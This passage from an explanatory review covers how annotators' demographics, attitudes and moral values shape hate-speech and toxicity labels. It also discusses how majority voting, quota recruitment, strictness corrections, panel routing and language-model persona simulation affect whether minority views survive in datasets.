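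Members of a targeted group sometimes see less hate than outsiders do in posts about themselves. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), Asian raters gave higher toxicity ratings than outsiders to content about Asian people, but Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women gave lower ratings than outsiders to content about their own groups. They may have given lower ratings because they more easily recognise friendly or ironic uses of words that outsiders know as insults.

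Members of the same group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. It argues that comparing insiders with outsiders wrongly treats everyone in a community as alike. For example, a gay annotator who uses a reclaimed slur with friends and one who remembers it as an insult from school could reasonably give the same post opposite labels.

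The studies don't even agree on which groups give more severe ratings, as the table shows.

| Trait | Stanford toxicity | POPQUORN | Measuring Hate Speech (Giorgi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No significant difference | No significant difference between men and women | Men less severe |
| Age | Under 35 more severe than 35–44 | Over 60 more severe | Older people more severe |
| Education | Advanced degree more severe | No significant difference | PhD less severe, high school more severe |
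| Religion | Religious people more severe | Not analysed | Religious people more severe, atheists less |

Only the result for religion is the same in both studies that examined it. The studies used different posts, questions and annotators, so a correction based on a finding from one dataset, such as "older people flag more", could make another dataset worse.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) looked at polarised posts, meaning those on which annotators split into opposing camps. In most of the datasets it tested, polarisation was linked to annotators' ethnicity, and gender was another consistent factor. Average differences between groups can still be small if a group's members rate some posts much higher than other people do and others much lower.

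### Attitudes and moral values

Demographic groups may label posts differently partly because their members tend to hold different attitudes. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that conservative annotators and those with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less toxic than others did, and posts written in African American English as more toxic. Data on annotators' race and age alone would not capture that difference.

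*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) studied 109 workers who labelled tweets sent to women in public life. Each worker first labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then sorted another 15 into types of hate speech. They also filled in questionnaires about personality, morality and sexist attitudes. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with labels that two members of their team had assigned and a legal expert had reviewed.

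In the first round, left-leaning workers matched the experts on 70% of tweets, compared with 63% for right-leaning workers and 58% for centrists. Men and women were about equally accurate. Women called more tweets hateful than men did (42% against 31%), but the difference was not significant in the second round.

The questionnaire separates hostile sexism from benevolent sexism, the idea that women are pure or delicate and need men's protection. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.47) and to call a larger share of tweets hateful (0.48). Unexpectedly, they tended to flag too much by the experts' standard rather than overlook misogyny. Hostile sexism correlated much more weakly with accuracy (−0.17). Right-leaning workers also flagged more tweets than left-leaning ones in the first round (42% against 29%).

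Carelessness could explain part of these results. The experts considered 64% of the tweets harmless, so a worker who called every tweet harmless would have been more accurate than the average centrist or right-leaning worker. A worker who clicked at random would have flagged about half the tweets, had low accuracy and given meaningless answers to the questionnaires. The researchers removed nine workers who failed an attention check, but there were only two checks, so some careless workers probably remained. The study is therefore only suggestive evidence that sexist attitudes change the labels.

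In the same project, interviews with nine other workers suggest that annotators often keep their own views out of their labels. Most put the task instructions first, partly because a client can refuse to pay for work it dislikes. One worker said "being subjective is a big no-no for me", but another assumed that clients were paying for personal experience. A diverse pool may therefore produce quite uniform labels unless the instructions make clear that the researchers want personal opinions and will pay for them.

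The D3CODE dataset covers a much wider range of cultures. Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to each rate how offensive 40 English comments were (*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, 2024). Participants then answered a questionnaire on six moral concerns, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation).

On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings by region ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and East Asia (a group that included Vietnam) to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

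Differences between individuals within the same country accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. The standard deviation of all ratings was about 1.3 points, so two random people from the same country would typically differ by about 0.9 points in their average rating, more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest regions. According to *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, a 2018 study by Salminen and colleagues with crowd workers from 50 countries also found larger differences between individuals than between countries.

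Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than geography. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher, a statistically significant effect. A one-point difference in a country's average care score was associated with a larger difference in ratings, 0.27 points, but this was not significant, which is unsurprising with only 21 countries to compare.

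Care also explains little of the difference between individuals. Even if care scores within a country had a standard deviation of one point, they would account for only about 3% of the variance between people, or 1% of all variance in the ratings, less than country does. The rest of the 39.5% could include differences in other beliefs, knowledge of English slang and use of the five-point scale. The study gives strong evidence that people from the same country disagree, but much weaker evidence that their moral values are the reason.

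Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE annotators randomly into two equal groups, and care was the only trait with a clear effect of its own in both. Some other effects appeared only for particular kinds of comment. For example, women may give higher ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution. About half of all the effects they found appeared in both groups, so many patterns found among roughly 2,000 people may not recur in another group recruited the same way.

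### Predicting one person's labels

A real difference between group averages can be of little use for predicting one member's answer. Suppose that 45 of 100 people in group A find a post hateful, and 35 of 100 in group B. Guessing "not hateful" for everyone is right for 120 of the 200 people. Knowing each person's group wouldn't improve the guesses, because "not hateful" is the more common answer in both groups.

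If we pick one person at random from group A and one from group B, they give the same answer 51.5% of the time. In 29% of cases only the person from A finds the post hateful, and in 19% only the person from B does. Group membership explains about 1% of the variance in the answers, but the ten-point difference between the groups would still matter to a researcher estimating public opinion, since a pool drawn entirely from A would overstate the share of people who find the post hateful.

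The ecological fallacy is treating a group average as a fact about each member. In real datasets, traits are also only weakly connected to individual ratings. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people judge harm from AI, ten of 13 annotator traits significantly predicted the ratings, but all the traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance. Including combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. Most of the variance came from differences between the items, which limits how much any trait could explain.

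Kumar and colleagues also adjusted the threshold at which Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, flags a comment. Accuracy improved by 22% when they set a separate threshold for each demographic group, and by 86% when they set one for each person based on that person's own ratings.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics improve a model's predictions of an annotator's labels once it has learned from that annotator's own labels. It used about 112,000 ratings from 5,002 annotators in the Stanford dataset. The basic model had a separate output layer for each annotator. A second version added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, a third version assigned annotators to these groups at random.

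Models with layers for annotators' real demographic groups predicted labels no better than models with layers for random groups. For men, macro-F1 was 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with random groups. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences was significant. But the model considered only one trait at a time and already had examples of each person's labels. Orlikowski and colleagues also expected demographics to matter more for posts that concern the annotators' own groups.

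A later study by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Demographics*, addressed some of these limits. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on five tasks with 2,614 annotators, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and the chatbot safety ratings in DICES-350. This time, the model received each annotator's age, gender, race and education together. The results depended on whether the model had already seen the person's labels:

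- For annotators in the training data, adding demographics improved predictions slightly. Adding an ID number for each annotator improved them much more, and combining the two was no better than the ID alone.
- For new annotators, demographics made almost no difference.

The small gain for known annotators came mostly from people with a combination of traits that nobody else shared. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. If only one annotator is a Latino man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him just as an ID number would, so the model can learn how he labels posts without learning anything about older Latino men.

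Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, did find a benefit from using annotators' traits. They used up to eight traits at once and trained a model to place annotators closer together if they gave the same labels. On the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the model's F1 score for individual labels was 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate output for each annotator and 0.415 for one that used only the text. They argue that the 2023 study found no benefit because it had too few labels per person to train separate outputs.

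This result does not show that demographics predict how a new person will label, because Zhang and Çöltekin divided their data by post, and nearly all the annotators in the test set were also in the training set. Eight levels of education, seven of political views, six age groups and five income bands give 1,680 combinations for about 2,300 annotators. With gender, race and sexuality added, many annotators must have had a unique profile that could identify them.

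The size of the gain also depended on how the models represented text. When Zhang and Çöltekin used RoBERTa, an older language model, their model scored 0.710 on hate speech and the text-only version scored 0.702, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The gap was larger for toxicity, at 0.645 against 0.613, but part of it could come from the training labels, since the text-only model was trained on majority votes and the others on individual labels.

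Zhang and Çöltekin also found that their model placed people with similar education or politics close together, which they interpret as a link between those traits and the labels. But the model calculates each person's position from their traits, so people who share many traits would be close together even if the traits had nothing to do with their labels. Repeating the test with annotators who weren't in the model's training data, as the 2025 study did, would be a better test of that link.

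The evidence so far favours Orlikowski and colleagues' view, although they mention a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than annotator IDs did. Demographics may still help in some datasets, particularly those whose posts target annotators' own groups.

### When background matters for recruitment

Balancing a pool by age, gender and race is usually enough when researchers want an average over many posts on mixed subjects. The average does not depend heavily on the exact proportions. In the example based on Kumar and colleagues' figures, LGBTQ+ people flag 41% of comments and others flag 30%, so the overall share is 31.8% if LGBTQ+ people make up 16% of the pool and 30.8% if they make up 7%. Researchers who need more precision should also consider religion, which made a larger difference than age or race in that study, though standard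 balanced samples rarely include it.

In a prescriptive project, demographic balance matters less than good guidelines, although annotators still need to recognise the slurs that the guidelines cover.

Members of the targeted group need to take part when posts attack that group, use its slang or contain reclaimed slurs, and when a dataset is meant to show how the group sees such posts. Goyal and colleagues' study found small average differences, but differences on particular posts can cancel out in an average, so this result is not a good reason to leave members out. Researchers cannot adjust outsiders' labels instead, because outsiders see too much hate in posts about some groups and too little in posts about others. Several members need to label each post because they also disagree with one another.

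Researchers need to measure attitudes if they want to explain why annotators disagree, or if they suspect that political views are affecting the labels. A pool with equal numbers of men and women could still consist mostly of people with similar views on sexism. For misogynistic posts, a questionnaire on sexist attitudes would be more informative than gender alone, but it takes more of the annotators' time. Asking these questions before the labelling can make annotators think about their identity while they work, so the researchers in the misogyny study asked them afterwards, although the posts can then influence the answers.

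Researchers who want to predict how a particular person will label new posts should collect more labels from that person, because collecting more demographic details helps much less.

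## Ways to get both consistent labels and diverse annotators

Most dataset builders combine the labels on each post into one, so recruiting annotators from many backgrounds does not guarantee that their views reach the finished dataset. Builders can keep more of those views by changing who labels each post, how they combine the labels or what they publish. Some methods make labels more consistent by removing minority views, which suits some projects but defeats the purpose of others.

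### What a majority vote removes

Majority voting is the most common way to combine labels, but Wang and colleagues point out that it makes sense only if a correct label exists and most annotators will choose it. The second condition can fail even when annotators follow detailed guidelines.

Suppose 1,000 posts contain a coded insult against a religious minority, and the builders have made sure that one of the three annotators on each post belongs to that minority. These annotators recognise the insult and label all 1,000 posts hateful. The other two annotators on each post don't recognise it and choose "not hateful". Annotators from the minority supply a third of the labels and always agree with one another, but they are outvoted on every post. Fleiss' kappa on these posts would be −0.5, which the builders could easily mistake for a sign of careless work.

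| Rule for combining labels | Result for the 1,000 posts |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | All "not hateful" |
| Drop disputed posts | All disappear from the dataset |
| Add two annotators who don't know the insult | All "not hateful", by four votes to one |
| One "hateful" vote is enough | All "hateful" |
| Meeting | Depends on whether the minority's members persuade the others |

Labelling a post hateful on a single vote catches these posts but also mislabels many harmless ones. If each of three annotators wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, a one-vote rule would label 14% of harmless posts hateful, compared with 0.7% under a majority vote.

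*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines disagreements in HateXplain, where three annotators labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". They disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", so the dispute was only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates at this boundary because people draw it in different places.

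The evidence for a concentration of disagreement is weaker than the paper suggests. At least one annotator considered each of the other 545 disputed posts normal. The paper's significance test compares how often annotators disagreed on posts with each final label (68% for offensive, 51% for hate speech and 36% for normal), so it does not test whether 42.6% is unusually high. "Offensive" also lies between the other two categories, so even random errors in either direction could produce more disputes involving that label.

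HateXplain provides better evidence that annotators had read the posts, because they highlighted the words that justified their labels. For 58% of the pairs who disagreed at the boundary, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. This makes misreading a less likely explanation for the disagreement, although a careless annotator could highlight an obvious slur and then pick either label. The dataset has no information about annotators' backgrounds, so the "minority" here is whoever was outvoted on a post, which may be a different kind of person each time.

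### Recruiting by quota and having everyone label everything

Aroyo and colleagues set quotas for DICES-350, the chatbot safety dataset in which every rater judged every conversation. They crossed three age ranges with four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latino and white) and aimed for ten people in each of the 12 resulting groups. Every conversation therefore has ratings from every group, and researchers can compare groups without wondering whether one received worse conversations.

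The final pool was less balanced than planned. Of the 104 raters whose work passed the quality checks, 49 belonged to Generation Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older. The racial groups were closer in size, with 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino and 21 Asian raters. The other 13 described themselves as multiracial, a category outside the original quotas.

So many ratings can reveal disagreement between groups. In one of the 350 conversations in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Seventy percent of Black raters called the exchange unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. At those rates, a majority vote of three Black raters would label it unsafe 78% of the time, and a majority vote of three white raters 30% of the time. The researchers picked this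 conversation as an illustration, and with about 25 people in each group, chance would produce a gap this large in a handful of the conversations. But the history of lynching is a good reason to think this gap is real.

Aroyo and colleagues report much higher disagreement in the diverse pool, even with quotas, and they had trouble separating sincere differences from mistakes. The raters' majority vote also differed from the judgment of the company's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts saw a problem and the majority did not, and in 4% the reverse happened. The experts write the rating guidelines, so part of this gap probably comes from knowing the policy. Still, a builder who needs labels that follow a policy cannot get them just by making the pool more diverse and taking a vote.

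The method also takes a lot of raters' time. At the median of two minutes per conversation, each person worked for nearly 12 hours, and the 123 original raters together spent about 1,400 hours on 350 conversations. Even so, some groups remain small. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues found distinctive patterns among Indigenous raters, but there were only ten of them across both DICES datasets.

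Equal quotas help researchers compare groups, but they distort the overall average because small groups make up a larger share of the pool than of the population. Researchers who want to estimate public opinion have to weight the groups by their shares of the population.

### Training a small pool with varied members

Builders of prescriptive datasets can choose a few people with different backgrounds or relevant experience and train them together. In the example of the coded insult, an annotator from the minority would be outvoted on all 1,000 posts in a crowd that never meets. On a small team, the same person would only need to explain the phrase once, in a meeting. If the team then adds it to the guidelines and relabels the earlier posts, all 1,000 labels change.

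Small pools can be diverse in some ways and uniform in others. The Guest dataset of misogynistic Reddit posts had six annotators, five of whom agreed to have their details published. According to *AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), these five were four women and one man, all British, with education ranging from high school to a postgraduate degree. Across this pool and the 20 annotators of Dynahate, more than half had personally been targets of online abuse, which is arguably more relevant to the task than their age or education.

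No study in the earlier sections compares a varied pool of trained annotators with a uniform one under the same guidelines. Labels from Goyal and colleagues' specialised pools were close to the control pool's on average, so a varied pool may help only with posts that require particular knowledge.

A small pool also gives its members' interpretation great influence over the dataset. For *On the Interaction between Annotation Quality and Classifier Performance*, Lopez Long, O'Neil and Kübler (2021) re-examined 3,456 news comments that crowd workers had flagged as abusive. Two of the researchers relabelled one sample each and discussed difficult cases with the third. They kept only 46% of the comments as abusive and classified most of the others as argumentative, meaning criticism that did not insult anyone. Their reading may well be better than the crowd's, but one decision about what counts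 as criticism changed the labels of over 1,500 comments. They did not recheck comments that the crowd had accepted, so they could not find abuse that the crowd had missed.

Recruiting members of a targeted group also puts a heavy burden on a few people. If 2,000 posts attack a group and each needs a label from one of its members, two members in a trained pool would each have to read 1,000 posts, whereas 100 members in a crowd would each read 20. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend adequate pay, voluntary participation with clear warnings, and mental health support. They also warn against treating a few annotators as spokespeople for a whole community.

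### Publishing individual labels and modelling the annotators

If dataset builders publish each annotator's label, users can combine the labels differently from the builders. Someone studying religious hate could, for instance, count only the votes of Muslim annotators. That requires information about the annotators as well as their labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists several datasets that provide it. One, the Indonesian IndoToxic2024, records annotators' religion, ethnicity, disability and presidential vote, among other traits.

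Individual labels from a large crowd are often spread too thinly for this purpose. To have enough data on each annotator and post, Zhang and Çöltekin filtered the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, keeping only annotators with at least 20 labels and posts with at least two. This left only 6,227 of the 39,565 posts.

Researchers can also train a classifier on the individual labels. AnnoBERT, the model that Yin and colleagues developed, works in three steps:

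1. It summarises each annotator's past labels as ten numbers, which represent how readily that person flags different topics.
2. During training, it receives each disputed post twice, once with the annotators who chose "hateful" and once with those who did not. In each case, it also receives the label they chose.
3. For a new post, it receives the text and the annotators who labelled it, but not their labels, and predicts the combined label.

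On the Guest dataset, AnnoBERT had a macro-F1 of 69.3, compared with 66.3 for BERT, an ordinary language model that does not use information about the annotators. On disputed posts, the scores were 58.4 and 53.3. The test set contained 102 misogynistic posts, and the annotators had disagreed on all of them. AnnoBERT found about 38 of these posts and BERT about 31, but the scores varied enough between training runs that the difference could be due to chance.

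The gain shrank to 0.2 points on the full Dynahate dataset (76.2 against 76.0), but was 5.5 points when Yin and colleagues reduced the share of hateful posts to 8% (59.7 against 54.2). However, Dynahate's annotators wrote the posts themselves, so the model may partly have learned what each annotator tends to write.

AnnoBERT still outputs one combined label, so it does not preserve a minority view. It is more useful as evidence that even when annotators follow the same detailed guidelines, their habits contain information.

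Muhumuza and colleagues tested two simpler methods on HateXplain. One version of their classifier learned from the share of annotators who chose each label, rather than from the majority label. Another had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts, and averaged these outputs to classify a new post.

| Training method | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence in wrong answers at the hateful/offensive boundary |
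|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Shares of annotators | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot recover what the majority vote removed, so builders have to change the annotation itself. The experiment does not fully support this. It treated the majority label as correct, so a classifier that learned the outvoted annotator's view would have scored worse. Averaging 106 outputs is also close to taking another majority vote, as the researchers acknowledge. The fall in confidence is more encouraging, because a moderation team could use low confidence to decide which posts people should check.

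Jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues, predicts how each annotator in the training data would label a new post and lets the user decide whose predictions count for more, instead of taking a plain average (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *Venire*). A platform could give half the seats on a simulated jury to members of the group that a post attacks. This makes the choice of whose view counts explicit, but the predictions can only be as good as the labels collected from that group. Muhumuza and colleagues could not test the method on HateXplain because the dataset does not record annotators' backgrounds.

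### Correcting for strictness

Two equally hateful posts can receive different labels because one went to strict annotators and the other to lenient ones. Item response models, which psychologists developed for tests and questionnaires, estimate this effect and remove it. In a simple version for yes-or-no labels, the chance p that an annotator calls a post hateful depends on how hateful the post is (h) and on the annotator's threshold (t):

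log(p / (1 − p)) = h − t

A strict annotator with t = −1 labels a post with h = 0 as hateful 73% of the time, and a lenient one with t = 1 does so 27% of the time. If three strict annotators label one such post and three lenient ones label another, simple averages would make the first look much more hateful. Fitting the model finds the values of h and t that best explain all the labels together, so it can give both posts a similar score.

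The Measuring Hate Speech corpus uses a fuller version for its ten graded questions, and the shared reference comments link its workers. The estimates are rough when each worker gives few answers. With 26 yes-or-no labels, the standard error of a worker's threshold is at least 0.39. Ten answers on each of 26 comments could reduce it to 0.12 if all 260 were independent. Answers about the same comment are not independent, so the real error is probably between the two.

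A bigger weakness is the assumption that a strict annotator is equally strict about everything. For example, the conservative annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes* were lenient on anti-Black posts but strict on African American English. These tendencies could cancel out, so that such an annotator gets an average threshold and their labels go uncorrected. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues also found that South Asian and Indigenous raters reacted more strongly than others to how harmful a conversation was, a difference that a single threshold cannot represent.

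The corpus's builders removed workers whose answers fit the model poorly. This is a sensible way to catch random clicking, but it may also remove a worker who recognises insults that nobody else knows. Builders who want to preserve minority views should look at such workers' labels before discarding them.

Even a perfect correction for strictness would only show how an annotator of average strictness in that pool would respond, and that average would lean liberal if the pool did. Researchers who want to record individual opinions should therefore publish the uncorrected labels too.

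### Sending disputed posts to more people

Builders can collect one label per post and add more only where annotators are likely to disagree, rather than asking three people about every post. Koshy and colleagues developed such a system, Venire, for volunteer moderators on Reddit. Earlier audits of two Reddit communities had found that moderators disagreed on 13% and 23% of comments, although each decision was usually made by one moderator. Venire uses past decisions to predict how each moderator would vote, and recommends a panel when they are likely to disagree.

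Koshy and colleagues tested the idea on the Stanford toxicity dataset in a simulation:

1. They drew one of a comment's five ratings at random as the first decision.
2. The model predicted how 100 other raters would label the comment.
3. If the comment went to a panel, they drew a second rating, and a third if the first two disagreed.
4. They compared the final decision with the majority of all five ratings.

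When just over 30% of comments went to a panel, the labels matched the five-person majority almost as often as when every comment did. This would take 1.3 to 1.6 labels per comment, compared with two to three if every comment went to a panel. On a smaller and more realistic dataset, in which 34 Prolific workers applied a Reddit community's rule against rudeness, about 60% of comments had to go to a panel for a similar result. The model in that test had only 3,280 training labels, one per comment.

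The strategy that worked best selected comments where the first person's decision differed from the majority view the model predicted. Selecting comments where the model expected the most disagreement uncovered more disputes than random selection, but did not improve consistency, because when opinion is almost evenly split, another person is nearly as likely to side with the minority as with the majority.

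Consistency in this test means agreement with the majority, so the best strategy protects diversity poorly. When the model predicts that most people would miss a coded insult and the first annotator recognises it, the post goes to others, who will probably outvote that person. If the first annotator also misses it, the decision matches the prediction and no one checks it. The system therefore makes the error in the earlier example more likely to go uncorrected.

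Builders who want to keep minority views could send posts with high predicted disagreement to more people, including members of the group concerned, and publish all the labels instead of taking a vote. Koshy and colleagues did not test this. It would also depend on good predictions, which are hard to make. On the Prolific data, the model and human raters both correctly predicted whether a comment would divide people about 62% of the time. If none of the annotators who labelled the training data recognised an insult, the data gives the model no basis for predicting disagreement about it.

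### Language models in place of a diverse pool

Some researchers propose replacing part of a diverse pool with a language model prompted to rate posts as different people would. For example, they might describe a 60-year-old Black woman with a college degree and have the model rate how offensive she would find a post. This costs far less than recruiting people and spares them from reading abuse. The method only works if the model's ratings differ between profiles as real people's ratings do.

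Giorgi and colleagues had Solar, a small language model, relabel the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, giving it the real annotator's profile for each label. They then tested for differences between groups across 1,950 combinations of annotator trait and target. Human labels differed significantly in 900 combinations (46%), and the model's in only 65 (3.3%). In the 36 combinations where both differed, the size and direction of the model's differences barely correlated with those of the humans (−0.1). A dataset labelled this way would therefore capture little of the variation among human annotators, even with thousands of profiles.

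Models may not need a profile to avoid favouring one group. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) asked three models to label posts and emails without any profile. The models agreed about equally often with annotators from different groups. Agreement among the human annotators predicted a model's agreement with them much better than their demographics did. The models matched white annotators slightly more often on the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings, but slightly less often on the posts from *NLPositionality*.

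That result is reassuring about average agreement, but it does not show that a model can replace several annotators. A model that gives each post one label can agree equally often with two groups, yet its labels contain no information about where the groups differ. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-white annotators into one category, which could hide differences among those annotators.

In a more detailed test, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the spread of answers, using how likely each of 23 models was to choose each point on a five-point scale and the ratings from real groups. When given no profile, the models gave ratings closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. For models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the gap between white and Black annotators was equivalent to moving more than a third of the ratings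 by one step. The gap was about half as large for models with that training.

Adding a profile to the instruction-trained models moved their answers closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and profiles that combined two traits made it worse. Each comment had only about eight human ratings, so a small group's distribution of answers on a comment often came from one person. But Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with measures less sensitive to sparse data, and averaging over 1,500 comments also reduces the noise. The finding is therefore a serious reason not to use simulated members of a minority in place of real ones.

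Annotator profiles look more useful when the goal is an average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026). The table compares models given only the post with models that were also given an annotator's profile and reasoned about how it might affect the answer. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and a lower squared error is better.

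| What the model predicted | Measure | Post only | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's label | Balanced accuracy | 0.587 | 0.588 |
| Share of a group who find the post offensive | Mean squared error | 0.263 | 0.235 |
| Share of all annotators who find it offensive | Mean squared error | 0.191 | 0.128 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain that demographics have a small but systematic effect, which individual differences obscure until the answers are averaged. In their data, no single trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in labels on the same item.

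Some of the improvement may come from averaging varied answers rather than from knowledge about the groups. A model given only the post is likely to repeat its answer, so it may predict that everyone or no one will be offended. Different profiles produce different answers, and their average falls somewhere in between. If 40% of people are offended, predicting 30% gives a much smaller error than predicting 0%, even if the model is wrong about which people are offended. Testing the models with randomly assigned profiles would show how much of the gain depends on knowledge about the groups.

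The errors also remain large. A mean squared error of 0.235 means a typical error of about 48 percentage points for a group, and 0.128 means about 36 points for all annotators. Part of this error comes from small numbers of human ratings, but a researcher could not use such estimates to report what a group thinks of a post. With additional training, the mean squared error for all annotators fell to 0.075, or a typical error of about 27 points.

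Most of these tests used small or older models, and stronger ones may do better, although *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.2, also found that profiles gave unstable results and were often the worst way to prompt a model. In several cases, the calculated range for a group's average never contained the true value. The paper proposes starting with model labels, then collecting more human labels from the groups whose labels the model predicts worst.

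Language models can help builders test guidelines, find posts that may divide people and make rough estimates over many posts. They cannot yet replace annotators from a group whose views the builders have not measured, because builders can check simulated labels only against real labels from that group. If builders collect enough real labels for a thorough check, they may not need the simulated ones.

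### Three ways to spend 30,000 labels

A builder who can collect 30,000 labels could have six trained people label 10,000 posts, with three labels on each. The builder could instead get three labels per post from a crowd of 1,000 people, or 30 labels on each of 1,000 posts from a crowd of 300. The figures in the table are calculated as if everyone does the same amount of work and a group of interest makes up 13% of each crowd.

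| | Trained pool | Large crowd, K = 3 | Fewer posts, K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Labels per person | 5,000 | 30 | 100 |
| Posts two people share, on average | 2,000 | 0.06 | about 10 |
| Posts with no label from the 13% group | Depends on who is hired | 66% | 1.5% |
| Standard error of a post's "hateful" share, if opinion is evenly split | Not a sample of the public | 0.29 | 0.09 |

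The budget counts only labels and leaves out the cost of training. At the pay rate in the Stanford toxicity study, 30,000 labels would cost about $1,500. A 90-minute training session would add about $40 for six people, $2,100 for 300 and $6,900 for 1,000. Experienced annotators would probably cost more per hour, but training the large crowd would still be hard to justify.

The trained pool's dataset would suit a company that wants a classifier to enforce its policy. The builders could compare any two annotators on 2,000 posts, correct misunderstandings and settle new cases in meetings. The labels would be very weak evidence of what the public thinks, since even the most varied group of six people can't represent the public.

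Suppose a tenth of the posts, 1,000 in all, contain an insult that only the 13% group recognises. If one of the six trained annotators belongs to the group, that person would see about half of those posts and could explain the insult to the others, and the team could then correct all 1,000 labels. If none of the six knows the insult, all 1,000 labels would be wrong and the annotators would agree on them perfectly.

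Researchers could use the crowd's three labels per post to study average opinion across many kinds of posts. If the builders publish individual labels and annotators' backgrounds, researchers could also compare the 13% group's average with everyone else's. The dataset could also train a classifier to predict how a typical person from that pool would respond. However, it would be a poor record of opinion on any one post, and a majority vote would label only about 46 of the 1,000 coded insults hateful. Replacing some of each person's posts with shared reference posts would let the builders correct for differences in annotators' strictness, but the dataset would cover fewer posts.

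The dataset with 30 labels per post would be better for measuring disagreement and testing whether a model predicts it. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, report that even with 1,000 items, their simulations needed at least 25 raters per item to detect a difference between two models in mean absolute error. The datasets with 10,000 posts would usually be better for comparing models on majority labels.

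The 1,000 posts would include about 100 coded insults, each with roughly four "hateful" votes out of 30. A majority vote would miss them all. But if the labels are linked to annotators' backgrounds, researchers could see that nearly all the "hateful" votes came from the same group, which is strong evidence that its members recognise something the others do not. Four people per post are too few to estimate that group's opinion precisely. A quota of ten group members per post would reduce the standard error for an evenly split group from 0.25 to 0.16 without increasing the budget, though the builders would have to reweight the labels to estimate the views of the whole population. A dataset of only 1,000 posts would be small for training a classifier and could easily contain no examples of rarer insults.
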